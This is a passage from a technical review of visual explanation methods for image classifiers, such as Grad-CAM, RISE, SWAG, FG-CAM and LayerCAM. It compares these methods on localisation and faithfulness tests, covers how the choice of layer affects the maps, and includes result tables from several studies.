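SWAG uses superpixels without running the network on thousands of masks. It traces the class score back to the pixels with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, and averages the results within each superpixel. Hartley and colleagues start with about 300 superpixels averaging 167 pixels each, compared with 1,024 pixels for a cell in a 7 by 7 grid. They also tried forming superpixels from the gradients alone, so the borders follow changes in importance instead of colour.

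For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.125 | 4.76 |
| RISE | 0.124 | 17.48 |
| SWAG, superpixels from colour | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, superpixels from gradients | 0.095 | 0.10 |

SWAG was nearly as fast as Grad-CAM and had better deletion scores, but it was worse at finding whole objects. When the researchers turned the heat maps into boxes, using the best threshold for each method, Grad-CAM's box was wrong for 44.4% of images and SWAG's for 50.7%. A map that faded out from the centre of every image was wrong for 47.6%. Using more superpixels improved SWAG's deletion score, but localisation got worse beyond 200 to 300 superpixels.

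SWAG also depends heavily on guided backpropagation. With ordinary gradients, its deletion score on the ResNet-50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190, about the same as with an edge detector, which uses no information from the network (0.188). Superpixels can give an explanation clean borders even when the values inside them reflect little about the network.

Deletion scores may favour fine maps regardless of their quality, because removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network in ways that removing a patch does not. The unpooled guided-backpropagation map had the best deletion score, 0.074. But when Hartley and colleagues removed the marked pixels from a set of bird photographs and retrained the network on what was left, the unpooled map identified useful pixels less well than Grad-CAM, LIME or SWAG. The retrained network could probably recover much of the missing information from neighbouring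 pixels.

### Refining a map through earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM usually works poorly on them because it gives a whole channel one weight. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, proposed FG-CAM, which starts at the last convolutional layer and works back towards the image:

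1. Weight each activation map with Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, but don't add the maps together yet.
2. Divide the importance of each value among the values in the previous layer that contributed to it, and repeat until the grid is fine enough.
3. Add up the channels and set negative totals to zero.

For most layers, the second step uses this rule:

Iᵢ = Σⱼ (w⁺ᵢⱼ × xᵢ / Σₖ w⁺ₖⱼ × xₖ) × Iⱼ

Here xᵢ is an activation in the earlier layer, Iⱼ is the importance of value j in the later layer, and w⁺ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a later value has an importance of 6 and receives contributions of 1, 2 and −4 from three earlier activations. The rule assigns 2 and 4 to the first two, which keeps the total at 6, but assigns nothing to the third, even though it had the largest effect.

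Qiu and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet images with a VGG-16 that used batch normalisation. They subtracted the deletion score from an insertion score, which is the average class probability as the most important pixels return to a blurred image. Higher results are better:

| Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM starting from Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.285 | 0.466 | 0.506 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.109 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
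| 56 × 56 | 0.064 | 0.429 | 0.494 |

FG-CAM lost very little as the grid became finer, and it scored 0.521 at pixel resolution. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the same kind of rule but starts from the class score, reached 0.454 at that resolution. Starting at the last convolutional layer therefore seems to matter as well as the refinement.

These comparisons don't show how much FG-CAM improves on an ordinary coarse map. The researchers applied Grad-CAM directly to the earlier layers, where it does badly, and did not score the usual 7 by 7 map enlarged to image size. They also tested only one network design.

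FG-CAM needs access to every layer it passes through, and it keeps mistakes from its starting map. If Grad-CAM puts heat on an animal that the network could not use, as it did in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, refinement could give that animal a sharp outline. A variant of FG-CAM that keeps only the main patterns in the starting maps raised the share of heat inside the object's box from about 51% to 66%, with almost no change in the faithfulness scores. The maps are cleaner, but the box test can't show whether the removed heat was noise or real evidence from the background.

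### When a coarse map is enough

A coarse map is often enough to tell whether a network relied on a large object or its background. It can also separate objects that are far enough apart. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. RISE's 7 by 7 masks were fine enough to show that the evidence for "cow" came from a black sheep.

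Finer regions can be worse if the useful evidence is spread over a larger part. With a ResNet-50 on photographs of dog breeds, LIME had a better deletion score than SWAG. Hartley and colleagues suggest that LIME's larger regions matched a dog's whole head, while SWAG concentrated on the eyes and mouth.

Coarse maps are most misleading when the network's answer depends on something smaller than a cell, such as a small mark on a medical scan, or when the user needs to know which of two touching objects the network used. If a blob covers a hand and the phone in it, the network may have used either one. The user can check by hiding the hand and the phone separately, following their outlines, and comparing the class scores. This takes only two extra runs of the network, though the result still depends on what replaces the hidden pixels.

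## How the two families compare in tests

Researchers compare heat maps mainly by testing localisation and faithfulness. The two kinds of test often rank the same methods differently, and some tests give good scores to maps that explain nothing.

### Comparing a map with an outlined object

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object, and a method's score is its share of hits. No other pixel affects the score, and the test is easy when objects are large. In the PASCAL VOC photographs that Stalder and colleagues used, the labelled objects cover 34% of the image on average. A pixel chosen at random would hit about 34% of the time, and the centre pixel would probably hit much more often.

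Karjauv and Albayrak used five other measures alongside the pointing game:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total heat that lies on the object.
- Relevance rank accuracy looks at the hottest pixels, as many as the object has, and gives the share that lie on the object.
- Top-K intersection measures the overlap between the object and a fixed number of the hottest pixels.
- AUC is the probability that a random pixel on the object is hotter than a random pixel in the background.
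- Sparseness measures how far the heat concentrates in a few pixels. It is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 for a map with a single hot pixel.

The same map can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suppose an object covers 20 of an image's 100 pixels, and a map has a heat of 1 on the object and 0.25 everywhere else. The rank accuracy and AUC are perfect because every object pixel is hotter than every background pixel. But the background has as much total heat as the object (80 × 0.25 = 20), so the mass accuracy is only 50%. RISE's mass accuracy can be low for the same reason, since it gives irrelevant regions the average class score instead of zero.

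Sparseness doesn't use the outline, so a map with one highlighted pixel in an empty corner scores almost perfectly. The other measures reward agreement with the person who drew the outline. In one of Stalder and colleagues' photographs of a train, every method they tried highlighted the tracks. Most photographs of trains in the training set show tracks, so the network had probably learned to use them. A map that left out the tracks would have scored better, but it wouldn't have shown this.

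A faithful map can also score lower because it covers too little of the object. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, point out that a single part of an object may be enough to identify its class. If a network recognises a dog by its head, a map of the whole dog fits the dog's outline better than a map of the head, but it describes the network less accurately.

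### Hiding and restoring pixels

The deletion test hides the hottest pixels first and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first. If f is the class probability and L is the number of steps, the scores are:

Deletion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(image after k steps of hiding)

Insertion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(image after k steps of restoring)

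A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Hiding one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network for a 224 by 224 image, so researchers hide many at once or test only some of the steps. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, stopped after hiding 15% of the pixels, because images look less like the training images as more pixels are hidden.

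Insertion and deletion can miss different faults. Suppose an image has four cells, and the class probability is 0.9 if either of the top two cells is visible and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the two top cells first and second, while a worse map ranks them first and last. Both get an insertion score of 0.9, because restoring the first cell is enough. Their deletion scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so only deletion shows the difference. If both top cells must be visible for the probability to reach 0.9, only insertion shows the difference, because both maps get a deletion score of 0.1 while their insertion scores are 0.7 and 0.3.

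Both tests also assume that a single ranking of pixels can describe what the network uses. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if the best set of pixels at each size contains the best set at the next smaller size, the ranking with the best insertion score gives the best set at every size. This condition can fail, for example when an eye is the most informative small region of a face but the nose and mouth together are the best larger region. Some mask-based methods, including extremal perturbations, look for one sufficient region and don't rank every pixel, so they are hard to score with these tests.

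A simpler test, average drop, multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the cold regions, and measures the percentage fall in the class probability. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed the test's weakness with Fake-CAM, a map that is fully hot everywhere except the top left corner. Fake-CAM explains nothing, but because it leaves the image almost unchanged, it had the best (lowest) average drop with a ResNet-50, at 0.38%, compared with 8.61% for Score-CAM and 32.99% for Grad-CAM.

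Deletion has a similar problem. When Nieradzik and colleagues averaged scores over 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, a map of random numbers had a deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The random map should have come last in all 15 rankings, but it did in only two. This is probably another case of the fill problem, with scattered black pixels disrupting a network wherever they are. Insertion worked better, with the random map last in 11 rankings when the starting image was black and in 12 when it was blurred.

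Nieradzik and colleagues' alternative changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most harms the prediction, then undoes the changes in the order the map gives. The random map came last in all 15 rankings. However, this test has its own bias, which favors maps made from gradients. It takes the direction of each change from the network's gradient, and for changes this small, undoing a pixel's change helps the prediction roughly in proportion to the size of that pixel's gradient. Two gradient-based maps, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, took the top two places on all three datasets.

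Mask-based methods may have a similar advantage in insertion and deletion tests. RISE computes its heatmap from class scores for partly hidden images, and the tests also use partly hidden images. If black regions raise the network's score for a particular class, they can distort the map and the test in the same way.

### LaFAM and RELAX on self-supervised networks

Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM, which averages a layer's activation maps, with RELAX, which hides random regions and measures how much the network's representation changes. They used two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, one with SimCLR and the other with SwAV. SimCLR trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly, while SwAV trains it to assign such copies to the same group.

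The test images came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and from PASCAL VOC. The researchers excluded images with objects of more than one class, which left 11,294 images from ImageNet-S and 753 from PASCAL VOC. In each cell below, the first number is for RELAX and the second is for LaFAM. Higher is better on every measure.

| Measure | ImageNet-S, SimCLR | ImageNet-S, SwAV | VOC, SimCLR | VOC, SwAV |
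|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 88.29 / 92.14 | 85.47 / 89.90 | 91.63 / 94.68 | 82.73 / 93.62 |
| Sparseness | 35.26 / 49.70 | 31.49 / 39.92 | 36.04 / 51.00 | 32.36 / 41.61 |
| Relevance mass | 46.19 / 53.32 | 42.96 / 50.13 | 38.00 / 45.67 | 34.18 / 42.17 |
| Relevance rank | 58.13 / 61.44 | 53.64 / 64.69 | 54.55 / 58.73 | 46.40 / 61.05 |
| Top-K intersection | 71.21 / 76.59 | 63.83 / 71.68 | 67.82 / 75.05 | 56.22 / 67.63 |
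| AUC | 76.49 / 81.28 | 70.13 / 83.03 | 79.88 / 85.33 | 71.24 / 87.74 |

LaFAM scored higher in all 24 comparisons, and most of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet-S with SimCLR, for example, its 3.85-point lead in the pointing game amounts to about 435 images. Its smallest lead in the pointing game, on VOC with SimCLR, amounts to only 23 images.

A raised background, like the one in RISE maps, could explain some of RELAX's deficit in sparseness and relevance mass. It can't explain the deficits in the pointing game, relevance rank and AUC, because those measures depend only on how the pixels are ranked.

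The test settings probably worsened RELAX's results. Karjauv and Albayrak gave it 2,048 masks on a 7 by 7 grid to match the 2,048 activation maps in the layer that LaFAM used, but that number has no bearing on how many masks RELAX needs. Its developers used 3,000. Karjauv and Albayrak saw noise in the RELAX maps, especially around small objects, and write that smaller cells and more masks would improve the method but require more computation. They also enlarged all the maps without smoothing between cells, although soft edges usually help mask-based methods. They did not repeat the test with more masks, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain.

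All the measures except sparseness test localisation, but RELAX was not designed to find objects, and the pixels that preserve a representation may include the background. Using images with only one class of object also favours LaFAM, which shows all activity and would have scored lower for highlighting a second object. The results support using LaFAM to see whether a self-supervised network's activity falls on the main object. They don't establish that LaFAM describes the representation more faithfully than RELAX does, because the comparison did not include insertion or deletion tests.

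### LaFAM and Grad-CAM on a network with labels

Karjauv and Albayrak also compared LaFAM with Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier:

| Measure | ImageNet-S, Grad-CAM | ImageNet-S, LaFAM | VOC, Grad-CAM | VOC, LaFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 94.00 | 90.67 | 90.83 | 91.23 |
| Sparseness | 42.74 | 34.82 | 44.39 | 36.20 |
| Relevance mass | 50.28 | 45.89 | 40.44 | 37.13 |
| Relevance rank | 62.22 | 59.50 | 53.53 | 53.94 |
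| Top-K intersection | 75.07 | 69.09 | 65.46 | 63.42 |
| AUC | 83.12 | 80.45 | 82.87 | 84.00 |

Grad-CAM led on all six measures on ImageNet-S. On VOC, LaFAM led on three, but by very small margins. Its 0.4-point lead in the pointing game amounts to three images.

The change between datasets may come more from the labels than from the methods. Grad-CAM explained the class the network predicted, and the network had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which don't match VOC's. When a VOC photograph shows a person on a sofa, the network may predict "sofa" while the outline marks the person, so a correct map for "sofa" counts as a failure.

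Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet-S suggests that weighting the channels by class helps find the object. The gain is modest, however, as a plain average of the channels already put the hottest pixel on the object in 91% of the images.

### Grad-CAM, RISE and learned masks

Stalder and colleagues compared their Explainer, a second network that predicts masks, with Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbations and iGOS++, which also searches for a mask. They scored each map pixel by pixel against the outlined objects, using IoU and accuracy, which is 100% minus the average difference between the map and the outline. They also scored an empty map and a completely full one. These are the results for VGG-16, in percent:

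| Map | VOC accuracy | VOC IoU | COCO accuracy | COCO IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.29 | 0 | 70.39 | 0 |
| Full | 33.71 | 33.71 | 29.61 | 29.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.53 | 28.78 | 66.31 | 25.63 |
| RISE | 56.98 | 28.62 | 52.35 | 25.50 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.91 | 34.95 | 57.01 | 29.23 |
| iGOS++ | 70.17 | 24.05 | 68.70 | 20.35 |
| Explainer | 74.60 | 38.04 | 69.90 | 31.59 |

The Explainer did best among these methods, and Grad-CAM had much higher accuracy than RISE. But an empty map had higher accuracy than every method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a full map had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM or RISE on both datasets. Accuracy favours small masks and IoU favours large ones, so neither is very informative alone. With a ResNet-50 on COCO, Grad-CAM had higher accuracy than the Explainer (67.25% compared with 65.30%).

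In a second test, Stalder and colleagues checked whether the maps separated classes. They kept only the part of an image that the map for one class marked, using nine thresholds, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For photographs of cats, the average probability of "cat" was 73% with the whole image. The results after masking were:

| Method | Keeping the "cat" region | Keeping the "dog" region |
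|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |

A good "cat" map should keep the probability of "cat" high, and a good "dog" map should remove the cat. RISE did slightly better than Grad-CAM at the first and much worse at the second. One likely reason is that RISE maps have a raised background, so thresholds at fixed heat values leave large parts of them in place, whichever class they are for. Keeping the same share of pixels from every map would have been a fairer test of whether RISE can distinguish a cat from a dog.

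These tests also suit the Explainer, because training on the correct labels encouraged it to outline labelled objects. The class-separation result is more relevant to faithfulness because it depends on the classifier's response rather than on an outline.

### Independent comparisons

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, did not have a method of their own to promote. They tested eight existing ones on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers. Besides the pointing game and average drop, they used ROAD, a version of deletion that replaces each hidden pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. The results include AdaSISE, which uses selected activation maps as masks and so belongs partly to both families:

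| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.30% | 14.96% | 0.201 |
| RISE | 91.94% | 14.02% | 0.170 |
| Occlusion | 83.66% | 94.77% | 0.238 |
| AdaSISE | 92.77% | 47.05% | 0.166 |

RISE beat Grad-CAM on all three measures, although it did worse than Grad-CAM in Stalder and colleagues' accuracy test. The pointing game uses only the highest-valued pixel, so a raised background does not lower the score. Occlusion, which is also mask-based, did worse than Grad-CAM on all three measures, so a method's family is a poor predictor of its score.

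How widely a map spreads its highlighting seems to matter more. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that mark scattered pixels. Blurring adds no information about the network, yet the average drop for integrated gradients improved from 96.85% to 44.99%, and SmoothGrad's ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185. The pointing game scores hardly changed. An image multiplied by a map of scattered dots is mostly black, so any classifier will perform poorly on it, however well the dots are placed.

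Vandersmissen and Oramas also checked, for each method, whether images that scored well on one measure scored well on another. Pointing game scores were almost unrelated to insertion, deletion and ROAD scores, with correlations between about −0.2 and 0.1. They conclude that good localisation does not imply a good explanation and advise against using the pointing game to judge heat maps.

They found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 between insertion and deletion scores, and concluded that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways. This conclusion may be too strong, because both scores are average probabilities, which tend to be high for images the network classifies confidently and low for images it is unsure about. Since a high score is good for insertion and bad for deletion, this would produce a negative correlation even if the maps were equally good for all images. Dividing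 each score by the original probability before comparing would help to show whether the correlation comes from the tests' definitions or from differences in the network's confidence.

Gevaert and colleagues reached a similar view of coarse and fine maps using a different approach. They tested each explanation method on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, checking whether it beat a random map by more than chance would explain. On full-size photographs, coarse methods tended to do well on the same measures, whether activation-based, like Grad-CAM, or mask-based, like LIME. Fine-grained gradient methods did well on others. The researchers suggest that coarse and fine maps may need different tests.

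Rankings also varied between images and between datasets. The gradient method DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most measures, but did worse on most images of handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues recommend testing methods on the data and network in question instead of relying on a published ranking. They did not test RISE, so their evidence about mask-based methods comes from LIME and KernelSHAP, both of which hide groups of similar pixels.

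### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons support the same caution. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including Grad-CAM, RISE, occlusion and LIME, on eight networks. Activation-based methods had the best pointing scores on convolutional networks when any point inside a box around the object counted as a hit. Tests with exact outlines showed that most of this advantage came from saturation, meaning the box test was too easy to separate good maps from mediocre ones. The ranking of methods also changed with the type of network.

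*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) kept only the pixels whose importance was guaranteed to survive small changes to the image. With a ResNet-18 and maps computed at the input, removing the top pixels lowered the class probability most steeply for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation and least for Grad-CAM. However, people normally use Grad-CAM at a late layer, where it works best. With maps from the final layer, the first removal step changed the prediction for most methods.

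A prostate cancer study, *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), found more favourable results for activation-based maps. The researchers wanted a faster replacement for occlusion in a network that classifies tissue slides. Of the methods they tested, gradient-based variants of CAM agreed best with the regions that pathologists had marked. Such agreement is useful in itself in medicine, because a doctor has to check the region a map highlights, but it has the same limits as any localisation test.

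Within the activation-based family, methods that use more computation often score better. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports a test in which Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM placed a larger share of their heat inside the object's bounding box than Grad-CAM did. The review still recommends Grad-CAM-style maps as a first diagnostic because they are the fastest.

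Møller and colleagues instead built a mask-based method, Ra-NEM, around the insertion test. It trains a second network to rank pixels. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and adjusts the ranking so that the classifier's output stays close to its output for the full image. Averaged over many steps, this is almost the same as maximising the insertion score. Møller and colleagues report high faithfulness scores, but a method trained on a test will naturally do well on it. Its results on other measures are more informative, and they report that it did well on several, including the stability of its maps.

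### Running time

Grad-CAM and LaFAM run an image forward through the network only once, compared with 2,048 times for RELAX in Karjauv and Albayrak's test. Stalder and colleagues timed six methods on the same graphics processor. Dividing their totals for a ResNet-50 by the 210 VOC images gives these averages for the five methods discussed above:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 |
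| Explainer | 0.05, after up to 12 hours of training |
| RISE | 13 |
| iGOS++ | 33 |
| Extremal perturbations | 82 |

At these speeds, training an Explainer for 12 hours takes as long as running RISE on about 3,300 images. Training one therefore saves time only for large collections of images, and each new classifier needs a new Explainer.

Speed doesn't depend only on the family, though. Score-CAM, an activation-based method, runs the network once per channel, or 2,048 times for the last stage of a ResNet-50. That is about a quarter of the 8,000 runs the RISE paper used for the same network, but far more than Grad-CAM needs. RISE's 13 seconds per image is a short wait for someone examining one surprising prediction, but at that rate it would take about a week to cover ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

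### Whether the maps help people

A map can do well in all these tests without being useful to anyone. *HIVE* (2021) used human studies with nearly 1,000 participants to test Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain. Of the three, BagNet classifies an image from small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of it with learned examples.

The explanations made participants trust predictions, including wrong ones, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for them to tell the two apart. This is plausible for Grad-CAM because, if a network mistakes one species of bird for another, the map for the wrong species will probably still highlight the bird, and a viewer may take this as a sign that the prediction is right.

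*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which different people judge very differently, and for hiding information that ProtoPNet and similar networks use. The first criticism applies less to the question of whether people could identify correct predictions, because that question has a right answer, and the second doesn't affect Grad-CAM.

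*HIVE* did not include a mask-based method, so it can't show which family helps people more. Spotting errors is also only one use of a heat map. An engineer who looks through hundreds of maps might find signs that a network relies on snow or train tracks, even if they couldn't tell from any single map whether its prediction is right.

### Choosing between the families

Someone who can't see inside the network has to use a mask-based method. For people with full access, the choice depends on how many images they have and what they want to know.

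Activation-based maps are better for screening large collections, software that must respond immediately, and a first look at a single image. Grad-CAM suits questions about a class, and LaFAM suits networks without classes. These methods also don't require running the network on artificially damaged images, which helps with convolutional networks that handle black patches poorly.

Mask-based maps are better for finding out what would happen if part of the image were missing. RISE has done at least as well as Grad-CAM in several faithfulness tests, and it can separate two objects that activate the same channel. It needs enough masks to suppress noise, and users should repeat the map with a different fill for the masked areas to see whether the result holds. Learned masks give the sharpest outlines and are fast once trained, but they need a separate check that the classifier depends on the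 region they mark.

The two families can also be used to check each other. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a control for methods that depend on a network's design. If Grad-CAM is no more faithful than RISE, access to the network's internals has not made it more faithful. If Grad-CAM scores higher, the result is harder to interpret, because RISE could have had too few masks or an unsuitable fill. When the two maps disagree about a region, the user can hide that region and see whether the class score changes.

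## How the choice of layer changes the explanation

Researchers usually apply each heat map method at its default layer. RISE and occlusion hide parts of the image, so their maps cover the whole network. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, so its map covers only the few calculations after that layer. Some of the difference between the methods' scores may therefore come from the layer rather than the method.

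### Splitting the network at a layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe the problem by dividing a network into two parts at the chosen layer:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first part, f_pre, turns the image x into the layer's activation maps, and the second part, f_explain, turns those maps into the class score. A heat map made at that layer treats f_pre as preprocessing, so it explains how f_explain used the activation maps, but not how f_pre produced them from pixels.

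In a ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map made at the end of the last stage explains only global average pooling and the final layer, while the first 49 layers serve as preprocessing. A map made at the end of stage conv3 would explain the last 28 layers, and one made at the input would explain all 50.

Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. A grid position over the dog may have strong activations that come partly from the snow, because its receptive field is much larger than the patch it covers. If the final layer relies on that position, a late-layer map highlights the dog. The map correctly identifies the grid position but misidentifies the pixels responsible, because it doesn't explain the earlier layers, where the snow affected the activations.

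Most methods can work at any layer. A gradient-based method can stop its backward pass at the chosen activation maps, and a mask-based method can hide parts of those maps instead of parts of the image. This lets researchers compare methods at the same layer.

### Two tests with grids of photographs

Rao and colleagues applied each explanation method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They selected photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and joined them into 2 by 2 grids, 448 pixels wide. For each test, they made 2,000 heat maps per method, and they enlarged the inner-layer maps to the size of the grid.

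The first test, GridPG (short for grid pointing game), uses four photographs of different classes and explains the score for one of them:

GridPG = positive heat in the correct cell / positive heat in the whole grid

If the correct cell has a total heat of 6 and the others have 2, 1 and 1, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same heat everywhere scores 0.25. Unlike a test that uses object outlines, GridPG doesn't lower a map's score for highlighting the background of the correct photograph, such as the tracks under a train.

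A faithful explanation can still get a low GridPG score, because the network processes the whole grid at once and any photograph can affect any class score. If two cells show different breeds of dog, for example, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed. A map that correctly highlights the second dog would then get a lower GridPG score.

In the second test, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three cells cannot affect its score, so any heat in them is wrong. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. A map that marked both equally and nothing else would score 0.5.

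DiFull doesn't test whether the heat inside the correct cell is in the right place, so a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful. Because DiFull is also an artificial set-up, Rao and colleagues ran a third test, DiPart, in which receptive fields could overlap neighbouring cells. The results were very similar.

### Results at the same layer

The comparison included two gradient-based methods that multiply values by gradients. IxG ("input times gradient") multiplies each value by its gradient, while IntGrad (integrated gradients) uses the average gradient as the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as all zeros, to its actual values. The main results were:

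| Method | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| IntGrad and IxG | Poor at the input, good at the last layer | Almost perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor at early layers, good at the last layer | Worse than on GridPG at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers | Good at every layer, slightly worse at later ones |
| RISE | Poor at every layer | Poor at every layer |

At the input, the gradient-based methods assigned positive attribution outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, IntGrad and IxG localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so the large gap between the methods in their usual settings came mainly from the choice of layer. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not come as close to Grad-CAM.

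For the ResNet-18, the match with Grad-CAM is expected. IxG at the last layer is the same calculation as HiResCAM, which gives the same map as Grad-CAM in networks of this design, apart from scaling and the treatment of negative values. IntGrad with an all-zero baseline also gives the same map, with the same exceptions. The result for VGG11 is more informative because its several fully connected layers allow the methods to differ.

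On DiFull, the gradients for disconnected cells are zero, so IntGrad and IxG assigned those cells no attribution, except for a little that spread across the borders when the researchers enlarged the maps. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it uses a single weight for each activation map.

Occlusion did well on DiFull because hiding a disconnected cell cannot change the score. Its slight decline at later layers probably comes from the patch being larger relative to each photograph. At the input, the patch was 16 pixels wide and each photograph was 224 pixels wide. At the last layer of the ResNet-18, the patch was five grid positions wide and each photograph was only seven, so many patches covered parts of two photographs.

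Rao and colleagues attribute RISE's poor results to its random masks, which credit any region that is visible together with the correct cell. The test also disadvantages RISE, because GridPG counts the raised background of RISE's maps as positive heat, and the researchers used only 1,000 masks. RISE's low scores here are therefore weak evidence that it ranks regions badly.

### More networks and an exception

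*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended study, tested seven convolutional networks, including a VGG19 and a ResNet-152, at many more depths. IntGrad and IxG improved steadily towards the last layer. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM stayed poor until close to the end, so applying them even a few layers earlier can make their explanations much worse.

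Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the class score backwards through the layers, was an exception. It localised well at every depth when it passed back only positive contributions, but poorly at the input when positive and negative contributions had equal weight.

Rao and colleagues explain that the positive-only rule preserves the signs of the heat at the last layer back to the image. The location of the positive heat in the input therefore depends largely on the last layer, even though the map has the resolution of the image. They also show that the rule can produce different maps for two networks with identical outputs, and can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output.

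### Smoothing a map made at the input

Input-level maps from IntGrad look noisy. Rao and colleagues remedied this by blurring each finished map, which requires no further runs of the network. On VGG11, a blur 257 pixels wide made the input-level maps localise better than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

The blur also made the two methods more likely to succeed on the same images. On VGG11, it raised the rank correlation between the localisation scores of input-level IntGrad and last-layer Grad-CAM from 0.34 to 0.80. The extended study found nearly the same change on VGG19, from 0.30 to 0.78.

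These correlations compare scores, not the maps themselves. Two maps that each put 70% of their heat in the correct cell get the same score, even if one marks a dog's head and the other its tail. The results suggest that noise caused much of the apparent disagreement between the methods, but they don't show that the methods highlight the same evidence within a photograph.

Smoothing also removes fine detail, which is the main attraction of an input-level map. Each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide, so a 257-pixel blur leaves almost none of it. Smoothing doesn't help every combination of method and network, since smoothing IxG brought no systematic improvement in networks with batch normalisation.

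### LayerCAM at earlier layers

LayerCAM makes usable maps at earlier layers by giving each position in an activation map its own weight. If S is the raw class score and Aₖ(x, y) is the value of channel k at a grid position, the map is:

LayerCAM(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y)) × Aₖ(x, y))

The inner ReLU sets negative gradients to zero. The rest of the sum is the same as in HiResCAM.

Whether a method averages gradients over positions matters most at early layers, where a channel responds to a simple pattern wherever it occurs. Suppose a channel detects vertical edges and has a value of 2 on a cat's ear and 2 on a fence post. The gradient of the "cat" score is 0.6 at the ear and −0.4 at the post. The average gradient over these two positions is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives both a heat of 0.2. LayerCAM gives the ear 1.2 and the post 0.

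A channel in a late layer is more likely to respond to something specific, such as an ear, so using one weight for its whole map does less harm to the explanation.

HiResCAM keeps negative gradients, while LayerCAM discards them. If two channels at one position contribute 6 and −4, HiResCAM gives the position a heat of 2 and LayerCAM gives it 6. A LayerCAM map therefore shows where some channels support the class, rather than each position's net contribution to the score.

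Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that LayerCAM produces reliable maps at different layers, with rough locations from late layers and finer detail from earlier ones. They also combine these maps into one. The tests by Qiu and colleagues support the reliability claim for VGG-16, since LayerCAM stayed almost as faithful on finer grids while Grad-CAM did not.

Separate weights don't remove noise from the gradients, though. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes noisy maps at middle layers to "shattered" gradients, which change erratically between similar inputs, and takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead. Averaging gradients over a channel, as Grad-CAM does, can cancel some of this noise, but LayerCAM uses each gradient individually. In the extended study by Rao and colleagues, LayerCAM's maps at the input of a VGG19 were weak and noisy. LayerCAM is therefore more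 useful at middle layers than at the input image.

### Tracing grid positions back to pixels

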